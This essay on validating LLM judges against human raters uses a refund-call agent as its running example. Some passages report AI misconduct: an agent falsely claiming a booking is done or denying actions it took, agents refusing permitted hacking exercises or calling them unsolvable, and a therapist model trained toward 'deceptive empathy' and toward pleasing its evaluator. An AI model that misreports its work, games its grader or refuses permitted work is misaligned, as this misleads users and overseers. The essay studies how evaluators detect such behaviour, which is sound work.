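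Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Language Models to Measure Instruction Quality*, trained models to rate teaching from transcripts. One criterion was how well teachers explained their own thinking while working through a problem. Human raters correlated with each other at only 0.34 on it, while the best model correlated with the human labels at 0.56. This doesn't mean the model is better than the raters' true standard, because even a model that matched that standard perfectly would correlate with the labels at only about 0.58 if each came from one person, or 0.71 if each averaged two people's ratings. In this dataset, each label came from one, two or three people.

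The comparison between judges and people therefore has to be like for like. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five judges with three human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. These are average correlations between pairs of raters:

| Criterion | Two people | A judge and a person | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
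| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Freedom from invented content | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Comparing the judges with the average of the three people would have raised the 0.42 in the first row to 0.52. The judges would then have seemed to beat the human figure of 0.47, even though their scores were the same.

On the checkable criterion, the judges agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with one another, compared with 58% for language and 66% for invented content. Disagreement among people can't fully explain the two lower figures, because people agreed with one another much better than the judges agreed with them. The judges also agreed with one another about as well as people did, which suggests that they shared a standard that differed from people's. Adding more judges of the same kind would make the scores more stable but wouldn't correct that standard.

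Evaluators can rule out human disagreement as an explanation more directly by choosing cases on which people agree. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and every pair's ratings correlated at 0.93 or higher. If a judge's ratings differed much from theirs, human disagreement would not explain the difference. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that judges tended to agree more with people where people agreed with each other, at least for overall ratings of how well models followed instructions. But those cases may just be easier, so this doesn't prove that unreliable labels caused the lower agreement elsewhere.

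### When the rule itself is unclear

People sometimes agree about what a text contains and still give it different marks. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes how three examiners and three model judges graded one answer in a Thai bar examination. Their comments identified the same missing citation. One examiner read the marking rules strictly, the other two put the answer in a higher band, and the models put it in between. The rules didn't say how to mark such an answer, so neither extra evidence nor a stronger judge could have settled which mark was right.

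When a rubric can be read in more than one way, someone who knows what it is for needs to choose between the readings. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether a model could clarify rubrics instead, using five judges and three existing datasets. The model rewrote the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most, drawing on the judges' reasons but no human ratings. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several raters, but their agreement with human experts didn't measurably change. On the medical and dialogue datasets, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

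Human disagreement can also indicate missing evidence. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. A separate group of physicians had marked which prompts lacked context or used ambiguous wording, and which involved real medical uncertainty. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while medical uncertainty alone had no detectable effect. An evaluator should therefore check whether the physicians had enough information before treating their level of agreement as the limit for a judge. But these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better information wouldn't remove most of it.

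## Can a reader score what a participant felt or an agent intended?

A physician who lacks context can sometimes find it in a fuller record. It is harder to find out whether a customer felt understood, because the transcript shows this only if she says so. An agent's reasons can be just as hard to find. When the Denver agent told the customer her flight was booked, it may have misread "pending", or it may have ignored the word so it could finish the task. A reader has to infer the feeling and the reason, but the customer can report what she felt, and anyone in the conversation can ask a question.

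### Hearing every word without taking part

Psychologists have measured what the chance to ask questions is worth, using a task with known right answers. In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), Schober and Clark had one person describe a set of odd geometric figures so that a partner could put a matching set in the same order. The two talked freely and repeated the task over several rounds. Other people heard every word and tried to arrange the figures too, but they couldn't speak. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, summarise the results:

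| Listener | Figures matched correctly |
|---|---|
| The partner, who could speak | Nearly all |
| Overhearers who listened from the first round | About 80% in round 1, about 90% by round 4 |
| Overhearers who started at round 3 | 68–73% |

The late starters did worst even when they could stop and restart the recording. Going back over a conversation, one of the main advantages of a transcript, didn't make up for missing the rounds in which the pair agreed what to call each figure. A judge that reads only a customer's third call about the same problem is in a similar position.

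The usual explanation is that people in a conversation check their understanding as they go. In an example from Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in communication* (1991), Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats part of his question, "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she says no. Alan found out that his first attempt hadn't worked because Barbara could tell him. Speakers keep checking until both people believe they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. They have no reason to wait for an overhearer, who may understand sooner, later or not at all.

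Speakers seem to know that listening to a conversation differs from taking part in it. When Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) gave speakers a new partner who had only overheard the earlier rounds, the speakers went back to longer descriptions.

A text judge is always an overhearer. Madureira and Schlangen's *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) makes the same comparison for dialogue systems trained on other people's conversations. Wang, Li and colleagues tested seven models as overhearers by giving them transcripts of ten pairs of students matching pictures of dogs and baskets. The students had matched every picture correctly. The three best models averaged between 46% and 77% accuracy, depending on the round, even though they could read the whole conversation before making any choice. They also didn't consistently improve as they read more rounds. These models are now old, and they had to recognise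 the pictures as well as follow the conversation, so part of the gap may come from poor vision. No people overheard these conversations for comparison.

A reader can also overestimate how well two people understood each other. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) had models read dialogues between people whose maps differed, and found that some models overestimated how much shared understanding the two had reached. A judge could make the same mistake about a customer and an agent if it assumes they were talking about the same item because both could see the same order details.

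For many criteria on an agent's rubric, the log makes up for this disadvantage. If a customer asks for "the cheaper one", the booking call shows which flight the agent thought she meant. The log has no comparable record of what a participant felt.

### Guessing what a user thought

Lee and colleagues asked people to rate models they had used themselves. Other researchers ask outsiders to guess a user's opinion, and the outsiders often disagree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators compared 175 pairs of conversations and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying, or answered "About the same". They considered helpfulness, tone, clarity and fit with the user's way of communicating, but not whether the task succeeded. Two annotators gave the same answer only 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.19. Annotators agreed with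 the two model judges more often, in 59.0% of ratings, with a kappa of 0.34.

Ties account for part of the disagreement. Annotators called 22% of pairs about the same, whereas GPT-5-mini did so for 7.4% and Gemma 4 for 0.6%. Without ties, agreement rose to 65.1% between annotators and 76.3% between annotators and judges. Annotators and judges are both outsiders, so their agreement doesn't show how well the judges predict the user's satisfaction. Agreement would be just as high if they all shared a wrong idea of what the user wanted.

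That risk grows when the right answer depends on who the user is. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) studied how people informally try out models on their own tasks. Judges compared answers to ordinary prompts and to prompts personalised for a particular user, whose point of view they then had to adopt. The table shows how often they preferred the same answer overall:

| Pair of judges | Original prompts | Personalised prompts |
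|---|---|---|
| Two people | 94.4% | 40.0% |
| A person and a model | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Two models | 90.9% | 100% |

The size of the drop is uncertain because the sample of personalised prompts was small and the figures for people varied widely. The models' perfect agreement is even less informative, because the researchers had picked examples on which the models largely agreed. Still, people agreed much less about what makes a good answer for someone else than about what makes a good answer in general. The researchers suggest that annotators had to keep track of more requirements and might not share the user's preferences. A description of the user would help a judge keep track of the requirements and might partly make up for the difference in preferences, but it would have to include the preferences that decide the case.

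*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, includes a pilot in which three outside annotators tried to predict participants' ratings of seven conversations. On six of the conversations, one annotator matched the participants' yes-or-no ratings 73.4% of the time and their choices between pairs 63.6% of the time. That is useful but far from exact, and it comes from only one person and six conversations.

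Even someone who took part may not know how the other person felt. *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study of the therapeutic alliance, the quality of the working relationship between a client and a therapist. Models' ratings of the alliance from counselling sessions correlated better with people's ratings than clients' ratings did with therapists'. The therapist could ask questions throughout the session but still had to infer what the client wasn't saying. An evaluator who wants to know whether the client trusted the therapist therefore needs the client's rating and can't substitute the therapist's.

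### Filling in the client's questionnaire

Clinics often give clients a short questionnaire after a session, and some researchers now have a model fill it in. In ClientCAST, a method by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, a model receives a client's problems, symptoms and personality traits, plays that client in a session with an AI therapist, and then answers five standard questionnaires about the result of the session, the alliance with the therapist and the client's feelings.

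They tested the questionnaires on human counselling sessions from public videos, 213 labelled high quality and 87 low quality. The models' answers distinguished the two groups. But the labels reflect the principles of motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change, not what the clients thought. The test therefore supports using the answers as a rough measure of counselling quality, but it can't show that a real client would have given the same answers, because a client may feel patronised even in a session that follows those principles well.

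The simulated clients also reproduced personality traits less accurately than symptoms. Across the four models, recall ranged from 0.58 to 0.78 for traits and from 0.68 to 0.86 for symptoms. The traits included resistance to the therapist and unwillingness to express emotion. Clients with these traits are the most likely to think something different from what they say aloud, so simulating the traits poorly matters more for a questionnaire about feelings than for a test of whether the therapist asked about sleep.

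Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, use a similar questionnaire to train a therapist model. GPT-3.5 plays patients who want to stop smoking or lose weight, and a separate copy of GPT-3.5 reads the conversation and answers 22 questions written from the patient's point of view. These four show how much the evidence in a transcript varies from one question to the next:

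| Question | What a reader can find | What only the patient could add |
|---|---|---|
| "The therapist took charge of the conversation." | Who chose the topics and asked the questions | Whether that felt helpful or overbearing |
| "The therapist did not judge me." | Critical or moralising remarks | Whether a neutral remark felt like criticism |
| "The therapist seemed to understand me." | Accurate summaries, and the patient's corrections | Whether she let a wrong summary pass |
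| "Did you learn anything?" | The advice the therapist gave | What she knew already |

A model's answer to "The therapist seemed to understand me" should be treated as a prediction of what a typical patient would say after the same conversation. Such predictions may be accurate enough to compare two therapist models over hundreds of sessions, if someone has checked them against real patients' answers. They are a poor way to identify individual patients who felt misunderstood but didn't say so.

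The average score rose from 3.45 before training to 3.98 for the best version. GPT-3.5 answered the questionnaire both during training and in the final test, so the therapist model may have learned what GPT-3.5 scores highly rather than what patients need. Baruch and colleagues acknowledge that risk and report that human assessments correlated only moderately with the evaluator's.

The wording of Baruch and colleagues' questionnaire creates another problem, because a therapist can score higher by talking about itself. Four of the 17 questions about the relationship ask whether the therapist revealed something about itself, for instance whether it "shared its feelings with me". This may build trust when a human therapist does it, but rewarding a model for it trains the model to talk about feelings it may not have. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024), in which clinical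 psychologists and peer counsellors noticed the result of such language, calls it "deceptive empathy" because it can lead users to expect genuine human care.

Iftikhar and colleagues were more careful about what they concluded from their transcripts. To avoid exposing vulnerable people to an untested AI counsellor, they took 27 published sessions with human counsellors and replayed the clients' messages to GPT-4, which wrote new replies. The clients never read those replies, so even after a long lecture from GPT-4, the next message was the one the client had written to the human counsellor. The researchers therefore didn't report psychologists' numerical ratings, and they defined collaboration by what the counsellor does, such as asking what the client would find helpful. They made no claim about whether the client felt like a partner in the session.

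Before that, seven peer counsellors had spent 18 months as its clients, bringing their own problems to the AI in 110 sessions and discussing its behaviour every week. They revised its instructions when it left something out, such as asking about the client's values. People trained in counselling aren't typical clients, but unlike the psychologists who read the transcripts, they could report what it was like to receive the replies.

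### Students who disputed their labels

In *When Youth Enter The Chat*, published in August 2026, Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues had GPT-5.1 label each sentence that students said to one another in maths lessons, for example as a question, a claim or off-task talk. One of the researchers then observed an eighth-grade class seven times, ran two focus groups, and interviewed four of the students. She also showed those four the model's labels for their own conversations.

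The observations explained silences that would look like a lack of interest in a transcript. Two students who were supposed to discuss a problem worked alone, and the gap between their tables made it hard to hear each other. Carlos hardly spoke but worked steadily on paper, while Drake talked a lot, so a measure based on talk would rate Carlos's participation as very low and Drake's as very high. The teacher also set periods of silent work and allowed only a minute or two for discussion with a partner. Tone sometimes showed whether "yeah" meant agreement or was only a filler.

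The students accepted most of the labels and disputed others for different reasons. While working on a problem, Ximena had said that maths made her angry, and GPT-5.1 labelled this off-task. She objected that she "was talking about math but not in a good way". The disagreement was over whether frustration with a task counts as part of it, not over what she had said or roughly what she meant. Her account of her feelings can't settle that alone. A teacher could keep the label when checking how much calculation went on, but should change it when looking for students who are struggling.

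Diego objected that GPT-5.1 had misread what he was doing when he spoke. He had counted "Sixty. Seventy." aloud, and the model labelled this a claim. He said he was only counting, and that a claim means "you're saying that's the answer". The researchers' definitions allowed for that distinction, so the model was wrong. Later he said he felt the answer was 28 "for some reason", which the model labelled as both a claim and a disagreement. Diego said it was a guess and asked why there was no label for guessing. A better reader might have recognised the guess but would still have had no label for it.

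Adult experts who labelled transcripts to test the models had struggled with some of the same distinctions. They sometimes needed to know a student's intonation or intention, or what the student was pointing at. GPT-5.1's F1 score against their labels (1 is perfect) was 0.82 for off-task talk but only 0.47 for disagreement. If such experts also missed an intention, comparing a judge with them can't reveal it.

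The study covers four students and excerpts from two lessons, too few to estimate how often labels are wrong. But its method is practical for evaluators of AI agents, who could show a sample of users their own transcripts soon after the conversation and ask what they meant and how they felt at particular points. Evaluators would show them the judge's scores only afterward, so that the scores don't shape the users' accounts.

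### Self-reports are unreliable too

Defenders of outside ratings can reply that participants are also poor witnesses. People forget, try to be polite, and explain their own behaviour in ways that make it look sensible. Ximena watched the clip a few weeks after the lesson, and by then she may have viewed her remarks more kindly than when she made them.

*AttuneBench* reports on one annotator who had also been the participant in one of the seven conversations and rated it again weeks later. This person matched 80.5% of their own earlier yes-or-no ratings, compared with 73.4% of other people's, but only 60.0% of their own pairwise choices, slightly fewer than for other people's. They gave the same rating as before for how clear they had been about their feelings, but a different one for how well the replies fitted. One person and one conversation can't establish a rate, but if people often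 agree with their earlier selves only 80% of the time, nobody should expect a judge to match their ratings 95% of the time.

Participants can misreport what they felt, so a single rating should carry limited weight, but a reader's inference can't replace it. Random errors in participants' ratings partly cancel out over many users. A judge that scores politeness as satisfaction makes the same error on every polite but dissatisfied customer, and more transcripts won't remove it. Self-reports can also be biased in one direction, since dissatisfied customers may not answer surveys. A company can reduce that problem by asking at the end of the conversation, following up with people who don't answer, and checking the ratings against what customers do next, such as calling again about the same problem.

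How much a participant's inaccurate memory matters depends on the criterion. If an agent obtained consent before charging a card, a customer who remembers otherwise is mistaken, and the transcript can show it. Her later report of whether she trusted the agent may also be inaccurate, but there is no better record to correct it with.

### Honest mistake or deliberate deception?

Evaluators often want to know why an agent made a false statement, because the remedy depends on the reason. If the Denver agent misread "pending", the airline can make the tool's status messages clearer, but that won't help much if the agent tends to report success whenever success is expected.

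A judge with the full log can establish that the statement was false and that the agent had evidence against it. *The Harness Is the Model* reports many cases in which an agent denied an action it had just carried out. A judge can't tell from the mismatch between statement and log what caused it. Calling it deception also implies that the agent had in some sense registered the truth and produced the falsehood in order to mislead. An evaluator can ask what the false statement depends on without settling the disputed question of whether language models have intentions in the way people do.

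Written reasoning sometimes answers this. If the agent wrote "the booking is only pending, but the customer will be happier if I say it's done", a mistake is no longer a plausible explanation. The absence of such a sentence proves much less. Suppose that half of an agent's false reports are deliberate, that 60% of the deliberate ones leave an incriminating sentence in the reasoning, and that honest mistakes never do. When a judge finds no such sentence, the probability that the report was deliberate falls only from 50% to 29%:

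P(deliberate | no such sentence) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29

If only 10% of deliberate reports leave a trace, the probability hardly falls, to 47%. These rates are invented, but such traces may well be getting rarer. The UK AI Security Institute has found, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The reasoning a model writes may also leave out something that influenced its action, and the provider may pass on only a summary.

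An evaluator who can run the agent again, and not just read the transcript, can restore the conversation to the moment after the false statement and ask, "What is the current status of my reservation?" If the agent answers "pending", it could evidently read the status correctly, although the question may have made it look again. If it repeats that the flight is booked, it may still be mistaken or still be misleading the customer. Unlike someone questioning a human witness, the evaluator can also put differently worded questions to separate copies of the same conversation, so that no answer influences the next.

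Asking the agent why it made the statement is less useful. The agent writes its explanation afterwards, and if the software has discarded its earlier reasoning, it works from much the same transcript as the judge. It may also have been trained to give acceptable explanations. The evaluator can learn from an admission, especially if it includes a detail they can check, but can learn little from a denial.

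Reruns under changed conditions test the explanations without relying on the agent's account. For the Denver booking, an evaluator could change one thing at a time:

| Change | If the agent misreads the status | If it reports success because success is expected |
|---|---|---|
| The tool returns "not yet booked" instead of "pending" | False reports should fall sharply | They should fall less |
| The instructions no longer stress completed bookings | They should stay about the same | They should fall |
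| The agent learns that the customer can see the status herself | They should stay about the same | They may fall, if the agent depends on not being caught |

Running the agent once under each set of instructions isn't enough, because its replies vary by chance. Suppose the agent falsely reports a booking in 30 of 100 runs under the original instructions, and in 10 of 100 runs when the instructions no longer stress completed bookings. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 31, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

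But the changed instructions might have made the agent more careful in general, which would also reduce honest mistakes. To check, the evaluator could count unrelated reading errors in the same runs, such as wrong departure times. If those errors fell just as much, the drop in false booking reports would be weak evidence of a motive. If they stayed constant, pressure to complete bookings would better explain most of the false reports, though any single one, including the Denver customer's, could still have been a mistake.

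## How to test whether text supports a criterion

Changing one thing at a time can also show whether a transcript contains the evidence a criterion needs. Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests by phone. The shop took its eight criteria from its human call centre and wants a text judge to score as many of them as possible.

### Name the observation that would change the score

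For each criterion, the shop's evaluators first write down what a grader would have to notice to change a pass to a fail. The judge will read what was said on each call and the agent's tool calls with their results, but it won't see timestamps.

| Criterion | What turns a pass into a fail | Where a grader could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | The wrong amount reaches the caller, or none does | The payment system, and partly the tool results |
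| Truthful confirmation | The agent says something that the tool results contradict | The words and the tool results |
| Clear explanation | The caller doesn't learn what will happen next | The words |
| Prompt replies | The caller waits more than three seconds for an answer | The recording, or timestamps |
| Lets the caller finish | The agent starts talking while the caller is still speaking | The recording |
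| Sounds sorry | The agent apologises in a flat or cheerful voice | The recording |
| Caller felt understood | The caller says afterwards that she didn't | The caller |
| Company greeting | The agent doesn't open with the standard greeting | The words |

*Inquesto Score* (Baali and Raj, 2026), a protocol for testing phone agents, shows how precise the middle column can be. It counts a talk-over when the agent's audio starts at least half a second before the caller's ends, and a slow turn when the reply comes more than three seconds after the caller stops. It also names the source of evidence for each of 11 kinds of failure. For instance, catching an agent that promised a refund but never issued it requires both a judge's reading of the call and the log of tool calls. If evaluators can't say what would lower the score for a quality such as "professionalism", they need to define it before testing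 a judge on it.

### Make pairs of calls that differ only on the criterion

Next, the evaluators take a good call and make a copy with one fault. They test truthful confirmation by changing "your refund is being processed" to "the money is in your account". They test sounding sorry by having the speech software say the same apology in a cheerful voice, and prompt replies by inserting four seconds of silence. They then compare the two transcripts before running any judge. The transcripts for truthful confirmation differ in one sentence, which the tool results contradict in the faulty copy. The transcripts for tone and silence are identical, so any judge that reads them will have zero paired discrimination. Callers' reactions may still reveal such faults in ordinary calls, which people grade in the next step.

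The evaluators also need pairs that differ in something irrelevant, such as the order of two sentences, because a judge that reacts to every change would otherwise look sensitive. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure both reactions:

S = share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes

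Evaluators should report S and R separately rather than average them. A judge that gives every call the same score has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, but each would average 0.5.

Chen, Chen and colleagues had seven judges decide whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. On average, S was 0.945 and R only 0.319. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed just 21% of verdicts. Anyone who tested only whether irrelevant changes swayed these judges would have thought them excellent. The researchers had set the cut-off between verdicts to keep S at 0.90 or above, and a looser cut-off would have raised R but lowered S. The shop still needs its own figures, because the study tested edits to scientific claims rather than to phone calls.

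People should decide which edits are relevant. Chen and colleagues had three annotators compare the sentences in each pair without knowing which one had been edited, and excluded any type of edit on which agreement fell below 0.75. The annotators caught a mistake in the supposedly harmless edits, where the software had padded sentences with phrases that add a claim, such as "as is well known". They thought 67% of a first batch of 46 padded sentences had changed in meaning. Rewriting the software's instructions three times didn't solve the problem, but a program that rejected listed phrases cut the share to 11%. The shop could make the same mistake by adding "I completely understand" to a call as filler and then testing whether the caller seemed understood.

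### Have people grade the text and the recording

Six people then pass or fail each of 200 ordinary calls on each criterion. Three of them, the readers, get exactly what the judge will get. The other three, the listeners, hear the recording and can look up the refund in the payment system. The groups need to be separate because someone who has heard a call can't read its transcript as if they hadn't.

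Each group of raters also needs more than one person. In *Development and Testing of a Novel Measure to Assess Fidelity of Implementation*, one rater listened to four recorded therapeutic conversations and two others read the transcripts. The three raters' total scores varied noticeably, and the researchers suggest that the readers missed intonation and stress. That may be right, but with only one listener, they couldn't separate the effect of hearing the recording from that rater's strictness.

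Even if the text contained everything, readers and listeners wouldn't agree perfectly, because every grader makes some errors. If both groups judge the same quality and their errors are independent, the expected correlation between one reader and one listener is √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ is the correlation between two readers and r₂ the correlation between two listeners. Dividing the observed correlation by this expected value estimates how closely the readers' standard matches the listeners':

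match = r(reader, listener) / √(r₁ × r₂)

The shop gets these results:

| Criterion | Two readers | Two listeners | A reader and a listener | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Truthful confirmation | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Clear explanation | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Prompt replies | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Lets the caller finish | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
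| Sounds sorry | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Caller felt understood | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Company greeting | none | none | none | none |

Readers judge truthful confirmation as well as listeners do. Their scores for clear explanation also closely match listeners' scores, but people within each group often disagree, so the shop needs a clearer rule rather than more evidence. Readers catch some interruptions and long silences because callers complain about them, but miss most. They can usually see that the agent issued a refund, but not that the bank returned it the next day.

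The row for sounding sorry is the most misleading. Readers agree with one another more than listeners do because they pass any call in which the agent says "sorry", so their scores reliably measure apologetic wording. If readers and listeners were judging the same quality, a reader's scores and a listener's should correlate at 0.69, but they correlate at only 0.15.

The match of 0.86 on the criterion about feeling understood is misleading in another way, because neither the readers nor the listeners know how the caller felt. The shop finds a correlation of 0.20 between the listeners' verdicts and callers' survey answers. Readers and listeners share an idea of what an understanding agent is like, but callers often disagree with it.

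The match is only a rough estimate, especially where graders in the same group hardly agree or few calls fail. If 8% of refunds go wrong, 200 calls contain only 16 examples, so the shop should add more from its complaints. Grading is also slow. Singh and colleagues' raters managed 10 to 15 conversations a day, and at that pace six people grading 200 calls each would need 80 to 120 working days in total. The shop should therefore use the first two steps to settle what it can, and have people grade only the criteria that remain in doubt.

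### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, reliability is the consistency of a score, and validity is whether the score measures what people take it to measure. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with rubrics, describes reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity, and distinguishes three kinds of validity. A rubric has content validity if its criteria cover everything that matters in a refund call. Its scores have criterion validity if they correlate with an outside measure, such as the listeners' verdicts. They have construct validity if they behave as theory predicts, for instance by falling when only the tone of an apology gets worse.

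Many evaluators check a judge by running it twice, but this tests only reliability, because a biased judge can repeat the same bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, partly by having them choose the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable, with a test–retest score of 0.992. But when the researchers showed it every pair in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, whereas a judge that ignored position would choose each one half the time.

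A reliability figure may reflect how much the graded answers differ in quality more than how accurate the judge is. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists, then calculated KR-20, a statistic for how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free labels. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.7%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 when only the spread in answer quality increased. The shop could therefore make its judge look more reliable just by adding some excellent calls and some terrible ones.

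Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects each item. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a lenient judge. It accepted 10.4% of the points missing from the answers and rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting a few items might have removed many of them.

### Prepare the records and validate the judge

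In *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps: define the purpose of the analysis, organise the logs, read some of them, turn the question into signs that a grader can find in the text, build a scanner, validate it, and use the results. A scanner is any automated check of a log, whether it searches for a phrase or uses a text judge. They demonstrate the steps in Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the UK AI Security Institute built with the company Meridian Labs.

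In their main example, agents scored surprisingly low on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The researchers read some of the runs and found agents declining steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" and "not able" found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently, so the researchers had a model sort the runs into four classes: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but still makes progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task).

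A judge can match the labels almost perfectly even when the definition behind them is incomplete. On 400 labelled samples, the scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998 for whether the agent had refused, and chose the right class 99% of the time. But when the researchers reviewed the results, they found agents that had abandoned an exercise and called it unsolvable. The definition of indirect refusal didn't mention this behaviour, so they added it.

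Refusals suit a text judge because agents usually refuse in writing. The high scores are also less impressive than they look, because the researcher assigned the labels directly and the team revised the definition after seeing the results. The shop should set some labelled calls aside and use them only after the rubric is final.

Dubois and colleagues also advise removing personal data from the logs and giving the judge any background it needs, such as the shop's refund policy. Graders should check calls that the judge passed as well as those it failed, preferably without seeing its verdicts. The guide also suggests removing incomplete runs, but deleting every call that ended early would exclude callers who gave up in frustration from the sample.

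The institute's *Scanners* explains that a scanner in Inspect Scout often returns a result only when it finds something. When a scanner looks for several kinds of finding and returns nothing for one of them, the software treats that as a "no", according to Meridian Labs' *Validation*. If the human label is also "no", the software counts the scanner as correct, even if the transcript contained no evidence either way. The shop should therefore make its judge return "Unknown" when the transcript lacks evidence, and count those answers separately.

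### Compare the judge with people and with a constant answer

The evaluators run the judge on the same 200 calls and compare its verdicts with the majority verdict in each group. They also calculate how well a rule that passes every call would match those majority verdicts.

| Criterion | Judge matches readers | Judge matches listeners | "Always pass" matches listeners | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
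| Correct refund | 93% | 91% | 92% | Have a program query the payment system |
| Truthful confirmation | 95% | 95% | 85% | Keep |
| Clear explanation | 72% | 70% | 68% | Narrow |
| Prompt replies | 88% | 74% | 75% | Add timestamps and measure |
| Lets the caller finish | 87% | 80% | 78% | Use an audio tool |
| Sounds sorry | 92% | 66% | 70% | Have people grade a sample |
| Caller felt understood | 80% | 77% | 72% | Have the judge abstain and ask callers |
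| Company greeting | 100% | 100% | 100% | Drop from the score |

If the shop had compared the judge only with readers, it would have trusted the scores for sounding sorry, because the judge matched 92% of the readers' verdicts. But the judge did worse at matching the listeners' verdicts than a rule that uses no information from the call.

On truthful confirmation, the judge caught 24 of the 30 faulty calls and wrongly failed 4 of the 170 good ones. Meridian Labs' *Workflow* explains that Inspect Scout's main measure is balanced accuracy. The judge scores 0.89 on this measure, while a judge that passed every call would score 0.50.

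All 200 calls passed on the greeting, so those scores can't show whether the judge would catch a missing one. Singh and colleagues excluded two of their twelve measures from their agreement analysis because the scores hardly varied. Before doing the same, the shop should find out why the scores are constant. If listeners fail some calls and the judge fails none, the judge is missing failures. Here the listeners also passed every call, and the judge fails a copy of a transcript when the evaluators cut the greeting from it. The scores are constant because the agent always plays the same recorded sentence.

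### Choose what to do with each criterion

The shop keeps the truthful confirmation criterion because readers' grades matched listeners' and the judge did clearly better than a judge that always gives the same answer. The shop may still want people to check some of the calls the judge passes, since it missed one in five faulty calls.

The shop narrows "clear explanation" to whether the agent stated the amount, the payment method and the arrival date. An agent can state all three and still confuse the caller, so the shop should rename the criterion "States the refund terms" and stop claiming that it measures clarity. The shop also needs to repeat the human comparison to check that people agree on the new wording.

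A program can check whether refunds are correct more cheaply and accurately than a judge can. Anthropic divides the work similarly in its example of a refund agent. Programs check that the refund went through and that the agent verified the customer's identity, and a model judge grades empathy and explanation. If the agent worked by phone, that judge could grade empathy only from the agent's words. Anthropic also warns that programs that require an exact sequence of tool calls fail agents that find another valid route, so the shop's program should enforce an order only where the refund policy does.

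Once the log has timestamps, a program can score how promptly the agent replies. Measuring interruptions requires the recording, preferably with each voice in its own file. Bogavelli and colleagues record calls this way so that their audio judges don't have to identify who is speaking. The shop should also check the audio tool's results against listeners' judgments, because a tool that counts every overlap would penalise an agent for saying "mm-hm".

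The shop has no dependable tool for judging whether an apology sounds sincere, so people grade a sample of recordings. The judge always abstains on whether the caller felt understood, and the shop asks callers instead. The judge also abstains on whether a confirmation was truthful when the log of tool results ends too early.

The shop leaves the greeting out of the score because every call and version would score the same on it. Anthropic points out that a test every run passes can still reveal when something breaks, so the shop uses a program to check each transcript for the greeting and raise an alarm if it's missing.

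### What dropping a criterion does to the total

Suppose the shop compares two suppliers' agents on four criteria, converting each result to a score from 1 to 5. The text judge scored tone without the call audio, so its 5 for agent A is a guess.

| Agent | Correct refund | Truthful confirmation | Clear explanation | Tone | Average with tone | Average without tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.67 |
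| B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.75 | 4.0 |

A leads if the shop counts tone, and B leads if it doesn't. Removing the guess doesn't prove that B is the better agent, but the shop can work out what would have to be true for A to win. If listeners scored A's tone as a and B's as b, A would lead only if

(11 + a) / 4 > (12 + b) / 4, that is, if a > b + 1

The shop can therefore report that B leads on the three criteria it could measure, and that A would overtake B only if listeners rated A's tone more than one point higher than B's. If the suppliers' contract depends on the result, the shop has good reason to pay listeners to rate tone.

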